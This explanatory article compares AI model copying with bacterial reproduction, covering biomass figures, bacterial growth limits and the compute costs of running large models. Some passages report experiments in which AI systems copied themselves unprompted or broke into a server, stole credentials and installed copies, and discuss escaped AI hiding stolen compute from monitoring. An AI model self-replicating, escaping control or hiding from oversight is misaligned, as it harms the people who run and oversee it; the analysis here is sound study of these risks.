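# How compute and hardware costs make AI copying unlike biological reproduction

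## Why AI copies are compared with bacteria

Artificial intelligence (AI) models and bacteria both multiply by copying. A bacterium grows, duplicates its DNA and splits in two, making every part of the new cell out of chemicals in its surroundings. An AI model is a computer file. Copying it is quick, but the copy does nothing until someone loads it onto computer chips and powers them. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all compared AI systems with microbes to judge how widely the systems could spread. They reach opposite conclusions, largely because they count different costs as part of the copying.

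### Life without brains

The comparison rests on the fact that almost none of the living world, by weight, has a brain. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every kingdom of life. It measured mass in carbon, because carbon content does not depend on how much water an organism holds, and put the total at about 550 gigatonnes (billion tonnes).

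| Group | Mass (gigatonnes of carbon) | Uncertainty (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 |
| Archaea (single-celled organisms on a separate branch from bacteria) | 7 | 13 |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and others) | 4 | 4 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 |
| Humans (included in animals) | 0.06 | not given |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 |

On central estimates, bacteria outweigh humans by more than a thousand times. The estimate for bacteria is uncertain by a factor of 10, so their mass probably lies between 7 and 700 gigatonnes. Only animals have brains, and some animals, such as corals and jellyfish, have none. Even including those, animals make up only about 0.4 percent of life by mass.

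A census by Bar-On and colleagues estimates that plants have more than six times the mass of bacteria, and puts the probability that plants are the heaviest kingdom at about 90 percent. This contradicts a 2015 Salon column, *Bill Gates and Elon Musk are wrong*, which said that bacteria outweigh plants and animals combined. Not long before the census, wider sampling below the sea floor had cut estimates of the microbes living there by a factor of about a hundred.

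According to *The Astrobiological Cat* in Philosophy Now, the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that being stupid is better than being smart for the survival of a gene line. His reasons were that bacteria survive planetary catastrophes and that human-style intelligence may shorten a species' life. Applied to AI, his argument would suggest that the capacity to multiply matters more than intelligence.

The census is weaker support for that than it seems, because it measures how much life exists at one moment and reveals little about how fast anything grows. About 90 percent of bacterial mass lies deep underground or under the sea floor, where the cells barely metabolize and the population takes between several months and thousands of years to replace itself. The bacteria of the soil and the open sea weigh only about 9 gigatonnes, less than the fungi. In the oceans, the fast growers weigh less than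 the organisms that eat them. About 1 gigatonne of photosynthesizing organisms, many of which turn over in days, feeds about 5 gigatonnes of consumers, some of which turn over only in years. Most of the mass of brainless life is plants, and much of that is wood.

Living things can also be ranked by movement (mass multiplied by distance travelled) instead of mass alone. On this measure, a small population with machines can outdo a very large one without them. According to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, all the world's bacteria and similar cells account for much less than 50 gigatonne-kilometres of active movement a year, while humanity's passenger vehicles account for about 40,000.

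### Two opposite conclusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, stress how easily software can be copied. They compare AI with human beings in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book. A person takes decades to raise and train, but a trained AI starts out as an adult, and its owners can copy it as often as they like at minimal expense. Population growth that took humans centuries could therefore happen in minutes. The copies can go only onto "as many computers as are available", but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that limit to rise, because industry keeps building computers and they think a superintelligent AI could use human factories and laboratories until it had its own.

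*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the virus evolution researcher Müller, the AI researcher Steels and the theoretical biologist Szathmáry, likens the use of controls on AI that could undergo Darwinian evolution to the use of antibiotics. A drug that kills most of a bacterial population leaves the resistant cells to multiply, and a control that stops most AI copies would favor the ones that evade it. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody decides and the systems that copy themselves best become common. The three write that "copying and modification are cheap" for models that developers publish for anyone to download. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

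Journalists use population language more loosely. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) likened the growth in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to the Cambrian explosion, when simple life diversified into many species some 500 million years ago. In its account, agents were multiplying because developers and startups kept deploying them.

In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), the geneticist Walter Bodmer instead used biology to contrast computers with living things. He recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, together with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He answered that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Bodmer worried much more about a genetically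 altered virus, because a virus reproduces. The Salon columnist had drawn a similar contrast in 2015 between bacteria, which move, feed and proliferate on their own, and the AI systems of the day, which extended the agency of the people who built them.

Others reach the same conclusion by considering cost. *Thinking inside the rainforest*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that in many messy environments carbon-based life is cheaper and more robust than silicon hardware, so even a superintelligence would have economic reasons not to replace it. Watkins, one of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointed to size. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are small, but a large AI model with its supporting software takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored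 network would attract attention.

Part of Bodmer's condition has ceased to hold since 2022. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into a computer and installed a copy there. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a break-in of this kind. The models exploited flaws in a web application, extracted the credentials that controlled the server, and transferred themselves and the software they run inside. They were following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment is evidence that models can do this, but little evidence of what they would do unasked. They also copied themselves onto an existing server whose power somebody was already paying for.

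The reply was to the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, who made his argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a commentary for the same journal. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild, without human supervision, would be very hard to stamp out. But he argues that we are not close to that point, because people still choose which AI systems to keep and which to discard, much as farmers do with crops and livestock. He does not consider selection by many breeders with different tastes to be natural selection. One of Boudry's readers added that every processor in the world has an owner who wants it for something else, so an escaped AI would have to steal computing capacity and keep hiding the theft.

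In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) raises the general objection to Bodmer's standard that no known organism replicates entirely by itself. Humans need a mate and a diet containing amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and viruses need a host cell's building blocks, metabolism and copying machinery. If dependence on the surroundings ruled out reproduction, no organism would count as reproducing. The objection succeeds against an all-or-nothing test, but it leaves open how much an AI copy needs from its surroundings, what that costs, and who controls the supply.

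### What an AI copy consists of

The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy like any other file.

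Running a trained model is called *inference*. The model works in *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the chips combine the text so far with the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step. A 300-word answer therefore takes about 400 steps, and each new answer requires its own computation.

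An *instance* is one run of a model, with its own conversation or task. Many instances can share a single loaded set of weights. If a thousand people question the same model at once, there are a thousand instances, but the chips may hold only a few copies of the weights. Bacteria have no equivalent, since every cell carries its own DNA and its own machinery for reading it. A count of AI "copies" can therefore refer to copies of the weights or to instances, and the two numbers may be very different.

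The calculations run on specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in *data centers*, buildings with the power supply, cooling and network connections the chips need. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two. Analysts can use this unit to relate hardware to the work it does. For example, Jack Clark's AI newsletter quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking what an H100-equivalent would rent for if it could run a human-level software engineer.

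### Three costs of making a copy

The phrase "AI can copy itself" blurs the biological distinction between replication and reproduction. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* uses *replication* to mean copying the genetic information and *reproduction* to mean making a new offspring. Richard Dawkins made a related distinction between replicators and vehicles. A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, such as a stretch of DNA. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* explains that groups of replicators came to build vehicles, the bodies that carry them. An AI's weights fit the description of a replicator well enough, and the chips are their vehicle, but the chips are built by people in factories, not by the weights.

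Making another working copy of a cell or an AI takes resources to copy the information, build the physical system that carries it, and keep that system running.

The nutrients a bacterium takes in supply the material for new DNA, the material for a new cell around the DNA, and the energy to keep both going. Because a single process provides all three, bacterial genomes never build up in large numbers without cells to hold them.

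Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing, but only after someone has paid for an expensive training run. Hintze compared several ways a language model could reproduce. Copying the weight file takes no more computing than any other file copy, and the result is exact. Having a parent model teach a new one from samples of its own writing took billions of tokens and days of chip time, even with one of the smallest pre-trained models, and the new model acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. Exact copies have no variation for natural selection to act on, which is a problem for anyone who expects AI to evolve as bacteria do. The argument made by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry requires cheap modification as well as cheap copying.

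Building an AI model's body, the hardware it runs on, means manufacturing chips, building a data center and connecting it to power. Copying the model's file does none of this. Computer scientists have found the same gap in much simpler programs that copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that such programs mainly copy a description, while the host system does the construction. In a simulation that system is free and always present, but for an AI model it is a physical industry that needs time and money to produce hardware.

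An AI instance needs resources for as long as it runs, just as a living cell needs food. It needs electricity and cooling for every token, and repairs when equipment fails. A copy stored as a file on a disk needs almost nothing, but it does no work.

By this accounting, an AI copy is more like a virus than a bacterium, because both supply information and rely on a host for the rest. Viruses are everywhere, so this dependence doesn't prevent them from spreading, but it does make the number of copies depend on the supply of hosts. To reproduce as independently as a bacterium, AI would need control of the mines, chip factories and power plants, and robots to work in them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when, if ever, AI could sustain and grow its own population this way without human labor.

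Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of minutes covers only the time it takes to put copies onto existing computers, while Bodmer's condition also includes the computers themselves. Both can be right over different periods. We need to test whether the comparison with bacteria overstates or understates how far and how fast AI could expand. The limit on expansion is the *carrying capacity*, the largest population that the available chips and power can sustain. The *doubling time* measures the speed of expansion, and it may change considerably once idle hardware runs out and every further copy has to wait for a new chip.

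## How a bacterium builds a copy of itself

*Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, is a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimeter long. Biologists have studied it more closely than almost any other cell, so it is the usual example of how fast life can multiply. In warm, well-aired broth it divides about every 20 minutes, and before each division it has to double everything it contains. A dried cell weighs about 0.3 picograms (3 × 10⁻¹³ grams), and half of that is carbon.

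### One division, step by step

Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, estimated how many molecular machines a cell needs for each step of growth. They checked the estimates against counts of about 4,000 kinds of protein at 36 growth rates. Their main example is a cell that doubles in 5,000 seconds (83 minutes), a moderate speed in the laboratory.

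The cell must first take in about 10 billion carbon atoms, usually as sugar, along with nitrogen, phosphorus and sulfur from dissolved salts. A glucose transporter, a protein that carries the sugar through the cell's membrane, brings in about 200 molecules per second, so about 2,000 transporters would be enough. Real cells have several times that number.

The cell turns some of the sugar into building blocks, such as amino acids for protein and nucleotides for DNA and RNA. It breaks down the rest to make ATP, a small molecule that powers reactions throughout the cell. The enzyme that makes ATP is a rotary motor. *The speed of life* (McCarty, 2025) describes how researchers in Japan attached a tiny gold bead to one of these motors and recorded it 8,000 times per second. The motor turned 134 times per second, and each full turn corresponds to three ATP molecules. Belliveau and colleagues estimate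 that a cell needs about 3,000 of these motors and about as many of the protein complexes that drive them.

While it grows, the cell copies its DNA, a single loop of about 4.6 million base pairs. Each round of copying starts about 70 minutes before the division that separates the two loops. *E. coli* can still divide every 20 minutes because it starts new rounds before earlier ones have finished, and a fast-growing cell may be copying its DNA at 10 to 12 sites at once. A cell born in a fast-growing culture already contains DNA that is partly copied for the divisions of its daughters and granddaughters.

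The cell also has to enlarge its envelope. It makes about 20 million fatty molecules for the membrane. One of the enzymes involved handles only about one molecule per second, so the cell keeps some 4,000 copies of it. Outside the membrane is a stiff wall, a mesh of sugar chains cross-linked into one giant molecule, and other enzymes insert new links into it as the cell lengthens. Finally, a ring of protein forms around the middle, the envelope grows inward there, and the two halves separate. Each half has its own DNA, motors and protein-making machinery, so it can start copying itself at once.

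### The ribosome limit

Most of the work of building a new cell is making protein. A cell contains about 3 million protein molecules with an average length of 300 amino acids. Ribosomes, large complexes of protein and RNA, make them by joining amino acids in the order specified by RNA copies of the genes.

McCarty describes a 2008 experiment in which researchers at Berkeley observed single ribosomes at work. They stretched a strand of RNA containing a folded loop between two plastic beads held by lasers. As a ribosome moved along the strand, it unfolded the loop, and the beads moved apart in small jumps. From this and other experiments, biologists estimate that a ribosome adds about 20 amino acids per second on average. Belliveau and colleagues assume 15, at which rate a cell needs roughly 10,000 ribosomes to replace all its protein in 5,000 seconds.

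A cell can speed up almost any other step by making more of the enzyme responsible. For example, making ten times as many copies of the slow membrane enzyme would add only about 1 percent to the cell's protein. This does not work for ribosomes, because only ribosomes can make the proteins of new ribosomes. Each ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, so at 15 per second it needs 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes, to make the protein for another ribosome. Extra ribosomes do not shorten this time, because each adds another 7,500 amino acids to the work the cell must finish before it can double. Even a cell made only of ribosomes, with unlimited food, would have the same minimum doubling time, which Belliveau and colleagues round to 7 minutes.

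Real cells need other proteins too, and these slow them down further. The growth rate λ (the fraction by which the cell's protein grows per second) is

λ = r × Φ × f / L

where r is the number of amino acids a ribosome joins per second, Φ is the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, f is the fraction of ribosomes at work, and L is the 7,500 amino acids in each one. The doubling time is 0.69/λ. At the top measured speed for *E. coli*, 17 amino acids per second, a cell that doubles every 20 minutes must have about a quarter of its protein in working ribosomes. (With Φ and f both at 1, the formula gives a floor of about 5 minutes instead of 7 or 8, because it treats half-built ribosomes as if they were already working.)

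Measurements show that as food improves, bacteria grow faster and the ribosomes' share of their protein rises linearly with growth rate, according to *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*. The exception is slow growth, where cells have more ribosomes than this relationship predicts, and many of those ribosomes are idle.

The limit may also explain what ribosomes are made of. By mass they are one third protein and two thirds RNA, and *Ribosome Composition Maximizes Cellular Growth Rates in E. coli* (Kostinski and Reuveni, 2020) derives that ratio from how fast ribosomes can reproduce. Other enzymes make the RNA, so existing ribosomes have less to make when a new ribosome contains less protein. But RNA production is also limited. *E. coli* has seven sets of ribosomal RNA genes per chromosome, each of which yields enough RNA for about one ribosome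 per second, and at the fastest growth rates the cell uses them at nearly full capacity.

*Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, has at least 13 sets of ribosomal RNA genes, according to *Is faster always better?*, a 2026 review. *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis From Fast-Growing Vibrio natriegens* reports that it has about 115,000 ribosomes per cell, compared with 70,000 in *E. coli*, and doubles in 9.4 minutes in rich broth. That doubling time is the shortest known for any harmless bacterium and is within a few minutes of the theoretical minimum.

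Physics alone gives a much looser limit. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) estimates the shortest time amino acids could take to meet and bond in water, then multiplies it by the number of bonds in a ribosome's proteins. The result depends heavily on the energy barrier to each reaction. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives a minimum doubling time of 10 seconds, 0.5 gives 8 minutes, and 1.0 gives about 3,000 years. The 8-minute figure is close to the record, but changing the barrier could make the calculation match almost any record, so the ribosome's measured speed is much better evidence for the minimum doubling time.

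### What one copy costs

Single-celled organisms that are short of energy produce about 10⁻⁴ grams of dry cell for every joule they use, a figure known as the growth yield. Dividing the mass of an *E. coli* cell by this yield gives the energy cost of a copy:

3 × 10⁻¹³ grams ÷ 10⁻⁴ grams per joule = 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules

One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a meter, is enough to build about 300 million new bacteria, including all their cellular machinery.

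Mehta and Kondev explain the yield by the energy needed to form chemical bonds. A cell that receives only simple nutrients must form about one new bond for every atom it contains, which gives a predicted yield of 3 × 10⁻⁵ grams per joule. A cell in rich broth, which supplies ready-made amino acids, forms about a tenth as many bonds, so its predicted yield is ten times higher. The measured yield lies between these two predictions. A larger cell needs proportionally more bonds, so its yield is about the same.

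Biologists who add up the energy for a copy reaction by reaction disagree about the total. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a 2026 reply to the biologist Michael Lynch, calculates that joining a cell's amino acids into protein takes 3.2 billion ATP molecules, or 55 percent of the cell's total ATP use. By Lynch's method, protein alone would take 22.5 billion. The gap comes from the energy needed to make the amino acids. Lynch counts more than 23 ATP for each one, while the reply counts 0.28, because *E. coli* gains ATP when it makes several of them from glucose. The dispute matters little here. At the usual energy value of ATP, the reply's total is about half a billionth of a joule and Lynch's protein figure is about 2 billionths, both lower than the estimate from growth yield but within a factor of about six of it.

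The physicist Jeremy England asked how little energy a copy could cost in principle. The second law of thermodynamics requires the total entropy, or disorder, of a system and its surroundings to rise in any irreversible process. A cell that assembles loose molecules into an ordered body must make up for this by giving off heat. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England showed that the minimum depends on how hard the process is to reverse:

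Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(P₁ / P₂)

Q is the heat given off, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules here. ΔS is the total change in entropy of the broth and cells in the flask. P₁ is the probability that one cell becomes two in a given time, and P₂ is the probability that two cells become one, with the other turning back into the food it grew from.

Nobody has seen that reversal, so England set an upper limit on its probability. He assumed it is less likely than the spontaneous breakup of every bond between amino acids in the cell. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would last around 600 years in water. This gives a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. *E. coli* gives off about 220 kT per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule per division, so it produces at most about six times the heat that the second law requires.

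England notes that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow far faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of the bacterium's reactions, including those in the ribosome, limits its growth much more tightly.

Physicists also disagree about how informative the bound is. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation from different assumptions and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but rejects the usual reading, which links heat to the rates at which organisms multiply and die. About 1 in 2,000 bacteria die per generation, by processes other than turning back into sugar and oxygen, and the heat they give off while growing has no fixed relation to that rate. With the real death rate in the formula, the minimum heat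 falls to 7.6 kT per cell, which is less than the energy of a single ATP molecule and about 50 billion times less than the heat a cell actually gives off. Kolchinsky also doubts that anyone can reliably rank two events as improbable as a cell's complete breakup and its exact reversal, and England's factor of six depends on that ranking.

### Forty-eight hours of doubling

Bacteria need few resources to copy themselves and can double in number quickly. In a standard classroom calculation based on these facts, one *E. coli* cell and all its descendants divide every 20 minutes for two days, and each cell weighs 10⁻¹² grams, including its water.

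| Time | Doublings | Cells | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 36 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.07 grams |
| 24 hours | 72 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4,700 tonnes |
| 36 hours | 108 | 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10¹⁴ tonnes |
| 48 hours | 144 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10²⁵ tonnes |

The last figure is about 3,700 times the mass of the Earth. At 3 billionths of a joule per cell, building that many cells would take more energy than the Sun gives off in five years. About half of that energy would be used in the final 20 minutes.

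This is *exponential growth*, in which a population grows at a rate proportional to its size. If N₀ is the starting number and T the doubling time, the number after time t is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Nothing in the formula refers to food, so it can hold only while food is plentiful. Suppose instead that the cell is in a flask with one gram of glucose as its only source of carbon. The sugar contains 0.4 grams of carbon and each new cell needs about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ grams, so the flask can produce at most about 2.7 trillion cells, even if they burn none of the sugar for energy. That is the flask's carrying capacity. The *logistic equation* adds such a limit, K, to exponential growth:

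dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of cells added per unit of time, and r is the growth rate when resources are unlimited (0.69 divided by the doubling time). While N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The population adds cells fastest when it reaches half of K, then adds them more and more slowly until it stops growing at K.

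With a doubling time of 20 minutes, the cells in the flask would reach half their limit in just under 14 hours. A kilogram of glucose instead of a gram would raise the limit a thousandfold, but the population would need only ten more doublings, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, to reach it. Faster division would bring the population to its limit sooner but would not raise the limit.

Real cultures don't follow the equation exactly. Cells moved to fresh broth may take several hours to adjust before they grow at full speed, and K changes when nutrients arrive or waste builds up. The equation also doesn't explain what sets K, which has to be calculated separately from the amount of whatever runs out first.

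### Growth outside the laboratory

Wild bacteria usually have less food and more competition than bacteria in a flask of fresh broth. Their doubling times are hard to observe directly, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimated them from mutation rates. They divided the number of mutations a species acquires per generation, measured in laboratory experiments, by the number it accumulates per year, estimated from samples taken from the wild over several years. The result is the length of a generation in years. For *E. coli* this is about 15 hours, with a standard error of 7.7 hours.

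| Species | Doubling time in the wild (hours) | Doubling time in the laboratory (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella enterica* | 25 | 0.5 |
| *Escherichia coli* | 15 | 0.33 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 1.1 | 0.66 |

Gibson and colleagues infer a median doubling time of about 7 hours for bacteria in the wild (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 14.2 hours), compared with a median of 3 hours in the laboratory.

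The method assumes that bacteria mutate at the same rate per generation in the lab and in the wild. Stress probably raises the rate in the wild, in which case the true doubling times are even longer than estimated. Natural selection removes some harmful mutations before anyone can count them, which Gibson and colleagues estimate inflates their doubling times by about 37 percent. Correcting for this would bring *E. coli* down to about 11 hours. Other researchers had independently estimated a doubling time of 1.9 to 2.4 hours for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from its ribosome content in a patient with cystic fibrosis, in line with the 2.3 hours estimated from mutations.

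At 15 hours per doubling, one *E. coli* cell would have about nine descendants after two days, and the 144 doublings of the classroom example would take three months. Even this rate overstates the growth of wild populations, because the mutation clock measures divisions but not deaths. In a population of stable size, one cell dies or washes away for every new cell.

Bacteria grow even more slowly where energy is scarce. Their doubling time there is the energy needed to build a cell divided by the rate at which the cell can collect it. Some bacteria in the rock beneath the ocean floor live on dissolved hydrogen so dilute that they must wait for molecules to drift into them. Mehta and Kondev calculate a doubling time of 1 to 100 years for these cells, consistent with observations. Most bacteria, by mass, live in similarly slow populations deep underground, so a doubling time of 20 minutes is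 not typical of bacteria as a whole.

Staying alive also takes energy, even for a cell that has stopped growing. Charged atoms leak through its membrane, and it has to keep pumping them back. Mehta and Kondev cite recent laboratory measurements that put the minimum power for a dormant cell at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. That is about 25,000 times less than *E. coli* uses when it divides every 20 minutes, but over a year it adds up to about 3 billionths of a joule, as much as the cell would need to copy itself.

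## What it takes to run one more copy of an AI

Unlike a newly divided bacterium, a newly copied AI model cannot start work at once. Someone first has to move its file to a suitable computer, load it into the chips' memory, start the software that runs it, and give it an input. If the model is already running, a new instance needs only an input.

A well-documented example is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. According to Nvidia (2026), it has 1 trillion *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Nearly every one of its 61 layers contains 384 blocks of parameters called experts. In each of these layers, a token passes through 8 experts plus one that all tokens use, so about 32 billion parameters are active for any one token. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes.

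### Moving and loading the weights

Moving a file of this size within a data center takes seconds or minutes. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), a post about the SGLang software for running models, compares ways of sending new weights for the earlier Kimi K2 to 32 servers with eight H100 chips each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Sending them through disk storage took several minutes. Broadcasting them from a few machines took 53 seconds, because most senders sat idle and the receivers got data they did not need. The transfer took 7 seconds when every sender took part and each receiver got only its own share. Moonshot's own tool, *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), updates the model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

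These times depend on data-center networks. Transferring the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take more than an hour.

The weights then have to reach the chips' own memory. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, measured this step for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on four Nvidia chips. Standard loading software took 45 to 117 seconds, although the connection could have carried the data in about 1.2 seconds. The software spent most of its time handling tens of thousands of small pieces of the model one by one. Storing the weights as one continuous block cut the loading time to 2.1 seconds, not counting an earlier, slower read from disk.

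Zhu and colleagues copied a model from one set of chips to eight others in the same rack in about 0.3 seconds. Each set passed the data to the next while still receiving it. When all eight copied from the same source instead, they shared its outgoing connection and took 2.1 seconds. *E. coli* takes 4,000 times as long to make one copy of itself as this system takes to make eight, but it builds the whole new cell in that time, while the model can only be copied onto chips that already exist.

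Even with the weights in place, the model may not be ready to work. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed complete startups of much smaller models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. These took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights took only 5 to 11 percent of that time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, loading took 7 of the 74 seconds. The server spent another 24 seconds compiling the model (translating it into efficient instructions for the chips), 17 starting the program that runs it, and 13 working out how much memory would be left for instances. Every server repeated all this work, though most of the results were the same. When the first server shared its results and the others did their general setup ahead of time, startup took 11 to 21 seconds.

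### Reading the input and writing the output

An instance begins with some input, such as a question or a document. In the first stage, *prefill*, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. Predicting the next token requires information about every earlier token, which the chips keep in memory to avoid recomputing it at every step. This stored information is called the *KV cache*, after the "keys" and "values", two sets of numbers that the model computes for each token. The cache grows as the text gets longer.

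In the second stage, *decode*, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips have to move the weights and the whole KV cache from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The rate at which they can move data this way is their *memory bandwidth*.

Reading hundreds of gigabytes of weights to produce a single token would waste most of the chips' capacity, so operators run many instances together in a *batch*. At each step, the chips read the weights once and use them to compute one token for every instance in the batch. They still have to read each instance's KV cache separately.

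The research organization Epoch AI worked out how long each stage takes. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total:

time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

In slightly simplified form, the two times are

compute time = n × B × (2N / F₄ + A / F₈)

data-movement time = s × (W + B × K) / M

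In the first formula, n is the number of tokens the chips process for each instance, and B is the number of instances in the batch. N is the number of active parameters, each of which requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A is the number of further operations needed to relate a token to the text before it. F₄ is the number of operations the chips can do per second with 4-bit numbers, which this model uses for its weights. F₈ is the same rate for 8-bit numbers, which the model uses for relating tokens.

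In the second formula, W is the size of the weights, K is the size of one instance's KV cache, and M is the memory bandwidth. The number of times the chips read the weights is s, which is once for the whole input in prefill and once per token in decode.

The attention computation for each token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the total attention computation for an input grows with the square of its length.

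### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI applied these formulas to Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 chips connected fast enough to work as one machine. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, and it can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. In the main example, each instance reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

In prefill, the rack takes about 0.7 milliseconds per instance to perform the 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 operations that the active parameters require. Relating the tokens to one another brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack moves the weights only once per batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of any batch of more than one instance.

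In decode, moving data takes longer than arithmetic. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the chips do this once for each of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 868 milliseconds whether the batch contains one instance or hundreds. Each instance also has a KV cache of about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the 1,000 tokens takes no more than 0.5 milliseconds per instance.

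Prefill leaves bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic circuits idle, so operators overlap the two. The chips start on the next batch's input while the current batch is still writing. The time for a batch is then

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

For a rack that runs at its advertised speed, this formula gives the following results:

| Instances in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each (seconds) | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Output per instance (tokens per second) |
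|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 11,000 | 16.5 | 667,000 | 61 |

Running a hundred instances takes only about 6 percent longer than running one. At a batch of about 870, arithmetic becomes the limit and the rack's total output stops rising. The rack can still accept more instances, but each one slows down all the others. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at a batch of only about 130, because longer inputs need much more arithmetic. These saturation points are approximate, since Epoch AI puts the arithmetic for decode at 0.3 milliseconds per instance in one step of its calculation and 0.5 in another. With the lower figure, the rack would saturate at about 1,100 instances instead of 870.

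An operator can choose any point along this range. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares a large batch to a city bus, which is slow but spreads its cost over many passengers, and a small batch to a race car. Anthropic's "fast mode" ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. The paper attributes this to smaller batches, which require no new hardware.

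Most large providers probably also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one step, so the chips read the weights fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Its full calculation, with this and several smaller corrections, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second for the rack.

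Real hardware runs slower than its specifications. Epoch AI therefore adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which runs each test on the actual chips and publishes the logs, according to its *About InferenceX*. The unadjusted calculation overestimated the speed in these tests by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, the chips did arithmetic at 65 percent of their advertised speed and moved data at 30 percent, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

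The overestimate was smaller for high-output runs, so the adjustment matters less for a busy rack. The adjustment lowers the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second, but this is an extrapolation because the largest Kimi tests used much less hardware than a full rack.

### Instances and watts per rack

The number of instances a rack can run depends on the speed we choose for each one. Epoch AI uses 35 tokens per second, close to what several commercial services deliver. That is about 26 words per second, roughly ten times as fast as people talk. At that speed, a rack that generates 400,000 tokens per second can run about 11,000 instances.

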